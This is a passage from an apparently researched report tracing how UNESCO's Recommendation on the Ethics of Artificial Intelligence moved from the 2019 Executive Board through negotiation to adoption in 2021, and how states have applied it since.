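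## From the Executive Board to the General Conference's decision and its results

The proposal was already before governments when Verbeek spoke in Geneva. On 6 March, two days after the conference, UNESCO (2019) announced in a press release that COMEST's study would go to the Executive Board in April, to open a dialogue with member states that would lead towards a new instrument. Azoulay proposed the agenda item. UNESCO's *Provisional Agenda and Timetable of Work* (2019), dated 8 March, lists it as number 42 of 43, among "additional items" that include a World Art Day and an International Day of the Olive Tree.

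The same agenda included Azoulay's proposal for a recommendation on open science and a plan for an international AI research centre in Slovenia, presumably the one Slovenia's minister had described at the conference. One of the Board's commissions was due to discuss the AI study on 10 or 11 April, and the full Board was due to hear the commission's report on 16 and 17 April.

### The Secretariat's paper and the Board's conditions

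In its paper for the Board, document 206 EX/42, the Secretariat covered the March conference and Mobile Learning Week in a single sentence, within a list of UNESCO's meetings on AI. It wrote that the March events had deepened the reflection already under way, but named no speakers and reported no conclusions. For the December forum in Morocco, it did report what the participants had called for. UNESCO had also described the March conference as part of a series in its press release, in the version that appears in ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*.

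UNESCO summarised the Board's discussion for the General Conference in document 40 C/67, without naming the members who spoke. The Board thanked Azoulay for bringing such a topical subject to UNESCO and concluded that it was time to start work on a recommendation. Many members valued mandatory reporting by states as a way to build capacity, exchange knowledge and find good practice.

The members also had conditions. They wanted UNESCO to avoid duplicating the work of others, especially other UN bodies, and asked Azoulay to report on that work at their next session in the autumn. They wanted particular attention to developing countries, which feared that AI would widen the gaps in technology and internet access. The Board named some remedies in its decision, including the transfer of AI technology, training and access to data. In its paper, the Secretariat had warned of growing inequality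 but had not asked for technology transfer, so this demand came from the governments.

The Board also set conditions on who would control the process. It wanted companies, researchers and civil society to take part, but the work had to be "clearly intergovernmental", with enough in-person meetings of government experts in Paris. It stressed the participation of African countries. Many members thought UNESCO should pay for the work from its regular budget, since writing norms is one of its statutory duties. They also welcomed voluntary contributions, which the Secretariat had suggested could cover part of the cost.

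In 206 EX/Decision 42, the Board placed the proposal on the General Conference's agenda and recommended that states invite Azoulay to submit a draft recommendation in 2021. In another, more cautious paragraph, the Board asked for face-to-face consultations in case the General Conference approved "a standard-setting instrument or a normative document", which suggests that some members had not fully settled on the form. Neither the decision nor the summary of the discussion mentions the March conference.

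### The OECD and the G20 act first

In May 2019, a month after the Board's session, the OECD adopted its principles as a recommendation. In June, the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed its own AI principles. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes these as drawn from the OECD's text.

In April, the Board had observed that there was no internationally accepted ethical framework for all uses of AI. By the end of June, China, India and Russia had endorsed much the same principles as the OECD's members, which weakened UNESCO's case for drafting a global standard. But well over 100 of UNESCO's member states belonged to neither the OECD nor the G20 and had had little say in either group's principles. UNESCO's strongest remaining argument was that its process would include them.

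### Resolution 37

Under UNESCO's rules, Azoulay had to send states the study and the Board's comments at least 70 days before the General Conference opened on 12 November. UNESCO issued document 40 C/67 on 30 July, 105 days before the opening. It included a draft resolution in which states would decide that a recommendation on AI ethics was timely and relevant, ask the Director-General to ensure enough face-to-face consultations between governments, and invite her to submit a draft in 2021. The preamble repeated the Board's wording on developing countries and technology transfer.

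The adopted resolution, 40 C/Resolution 37, seems to follow the draft closely. In 2021, the rapporteur quoted the first point in almost the same words, and UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats the third. The rapporteur paraphrased the second as a request for "a sufficient number of intergovernmental consultations", omitting "face-to-face". The rapporteur was describing negotiations held online, so the omission may not reflect a change to the resolution.

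The exact date of the decision is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives 26 November in its description and 27 November, the last day of the session, in its timeline. It refers to a "resolution vote", but there was probably no formal count. UNESCO's summary of the session, *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference 12-27 November 2019*, calls consensus the organisation's preferred way of making decisions and mentions no reservations about the AI proposal. The United States had no vote because it was no longer a member.

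UNESCO described its mandate as a mandate to draft the first normative instrument on the ethics of AI, but it would be only the first global one, since the OECD had adopted its recommendation six months earlier. UNESCO (2020) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres congratulated the organization and called AI "a critical frontier issue" for the whole UN system.

At the same session, states approved the work on open science and adopted a binding convention on recognizing higher education qualifications. They were therefore willing to accept a treaty in 2019, at least where UNESCO already had five regional conventions to build on.

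### Drafting and negotiation

The Secretariat had included a timetable in document 40 C/67. The COVID-19 pandemic moved the meetings online but hardly delayed them.

| Step | Plan of July 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Formed in February 2020 | Azoulay appointed 24 experts in March 2020 |
| First version | Five-day meeting in April 2020 | Six weeks of online work between March and May |
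| Public consultation | At least four meetings and an online survey, May to July | Eleven online regional meetings, workshops and a survey, June to August |
| Draft sent to governments | September 2020, with comments by 31 December | September 2020; 48 member states commented |
| Final report sent to governments | April 2021 | March 2021 |
| Negotiation | Two five-day meetings, in April and June 2021 | Two five-day meetings online, with 12 days of further talks between them |
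| Adoption | Autumn 2021 | November 2021 |

The blog barnoldlaw (2020), in *UNESCO AI Ethics Report*, reproduced much of the report that UNESCO sent to governments with the draft. More than 600 people completed the online survey and made over 50,000 comments. Other parts of the consultation drew about 1,000 participants. According to UNESCO (2020), it consulted Google, Facebook and Microsoft, among others. None of these three companies appears in the list of speakers for March 2019.

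The experts reported that their hardest task was to clarify what the principles meant and propose policies to apply them, because organisations already largely agreed on which principles to include. Their own additions included environmental protection, which they made one of the draft's basic values because other texts paid it little attention, and a proposed principle of proportionality, which requires an AI method to suit its aim and context and not carry excessive risks.

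UNESCO partly addressed the Board's concern about duplication by bringing other UN bodies into the drafting. UNSCEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* describes a joint contribution from agencies including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Labour Organization. According to UNESCO's report, the agencies wanted a more ambitious text, with stronger language on governance, human rights and what would happen after adoption.

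Individual governments paid for some of the work. Japan, which had helped to organise the March conference, paid for preparatory work on the draft, as UNESCO acknowledged in April 2020. The Netherlands and Kuwait supported the first negotiating session, and Japan supported the second.

About 300 people took part in the formal negotiations, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, including the United States. The April session covered only a small part of the text, so the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, organised informal talks in which 130 experts from 70 countries worked through more than 300 amendments. Governments therefore met on more days than the Secretariat had planned, but they did not meet in person, which the Board had asked for.

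Only a quarter of UNESCO's member states commented on the draft in writing, and just over half joined the formal negotiations, which seems to weaken UNESCO's claim to speak for the whole world. Small governments may not have had the staff for weeks of detailed talks, even online. Still, every member state had the chance to take part.

Most sources date the adoption to 23 November 2021, including the OECD policy database entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 24 November. Azoulay presented the text to the public on 25 November, according to Republic World (2021).

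### What became of the conference's demands

Transparency, which both Azoulay and Gurría had called for in March 2019, became part of a principle on "transparency and explainability". Under the text that governments agreed on in June 2021, transparency may require sharing a system's code or data where the system is likely to pose a serious threat to human rights. Singapore complained that the draft did not specify who should receive the code or data, and warned of risks to privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The objection was reasonable, since giving code to a regulator is very different from publishing it.

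Governments also weakened the language on transparency. Some wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the negotiators stopped describing access to information and being informed about algorithmic processing as rights. The text still says people should be told when a decision is based on an algorithm, but someone refused a bank loan on that basis cannot cite the Recommendation as recognising a right to know.

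The demand to include poorer countries had mixed results. Participants in the 2020 consultations asked for measures to narrow the gap between countries that produce AI and countries that only consume it. During the negotiations, Iran and others wanted the text to recognise a right to development. As a compromise, governments added references to development in the preamble, including one to the UN's 1986 declaration on that right. This was a modest gain, because a preamble gives background and does not ask states to do anything.

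The Recommendation's paragraph on living in peaceful and just societies draws on ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people, as the rapporteur explained after Britain asked for the paragraph's source. It is one of the few places where an idea from outside the usual Western sources clearly shaped the text, so it bears on the question of regional differences that the conference left open. The negotiators also kept a provision on teaching AI ethics in local and indigenous languages.

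Hochschild's demand for more than voluntary promises was the least successful. In the 2020 consultations, some participants suggested that UNESCO call for a stronger international legal framework. But in the final negotiations, Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the preamble. Several governments thought the words unnecessary because a recommendation is not binding, but they agreed.

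However, the non-binding form helped those who wanted strong language. Russia and Iran wanted to make a passage on open data subject to national law. A large majority refused, partly because a recommendation could not override national law anyway. Governments also declined to soften the passage on companies much further, because the text was not binding and they had just added the word "voluntary". Binding obligations might well have produced a more cautious text. States could accept ambitious wording because it committed them to little, which is also why Hochschild's objection still applies.

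Human oversight was kept in a firmer form than the other demands. Governments strongly agreed that the law should not treat AI systems as persons, a rule that stops companies from shifting the blame for harm to their software. Japan wanted to leave the question open.

### How states apply and report on the Recommendation

UNESCO expected states to report on what they had done, generally every four years, which would put the first round at about 2025. It has also developed two tools for applying the text. The Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government examine its laws, institutions and skills, and the Ethical Impact Assessment is for judging the effects of particular AI systems. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the tools with helping governments find gaps in their institutions.

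Russia had objected to both tools during the negotiations. It argued that UNESCO should provide such assessments only on request, that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job, and that a long section on monitoring was premature for such a new subject. The assistant director-general in charge replied that the tools were practical support within UNESCO's mandate and that UNESCO had done similar work for earlier instruments. Other governments pointed out that the text already limited the work on impact assessment to "interested Member States". This answers the complaint about interference but leaves a weakness, because a government with poor practices can decline to take part.

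Many governments have shown interest in the Recommendation. UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies. Bangladesh published its readiness assessment through the UN Development Programme in November 2025, as the *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). These are signs of activity, but they don't show what effect the Recommendation has had. A readiness assessment can show that a country lacks a data protection authority, for example, but the government still has to create and fund one.

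UNESCO also holds a yearly forum on the Recommendation. The 2025 meeting drew more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum on the Ethics*. IRCAI is the Slovenian research centre whose creation was on the Board's agenda in April 2019.

The main criticism today is that practice lags behind the principles. UNESCO largely accepts this. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined how companies govern their use of AI and concluded that the central problem was now implementation rather than awareness, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports that 31 per cent of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12 per cent offered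 structured and comprehensive ones.

UNESCO has responded with more practical help. It offers companies a way to check their practices against the Recommendation, with results that investors can compare. It also devoted its September 2026 forum in Riyadh to helping governments turn principles into practice. Its deputy director-general, Asa Regner, said at the opening that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace," according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).
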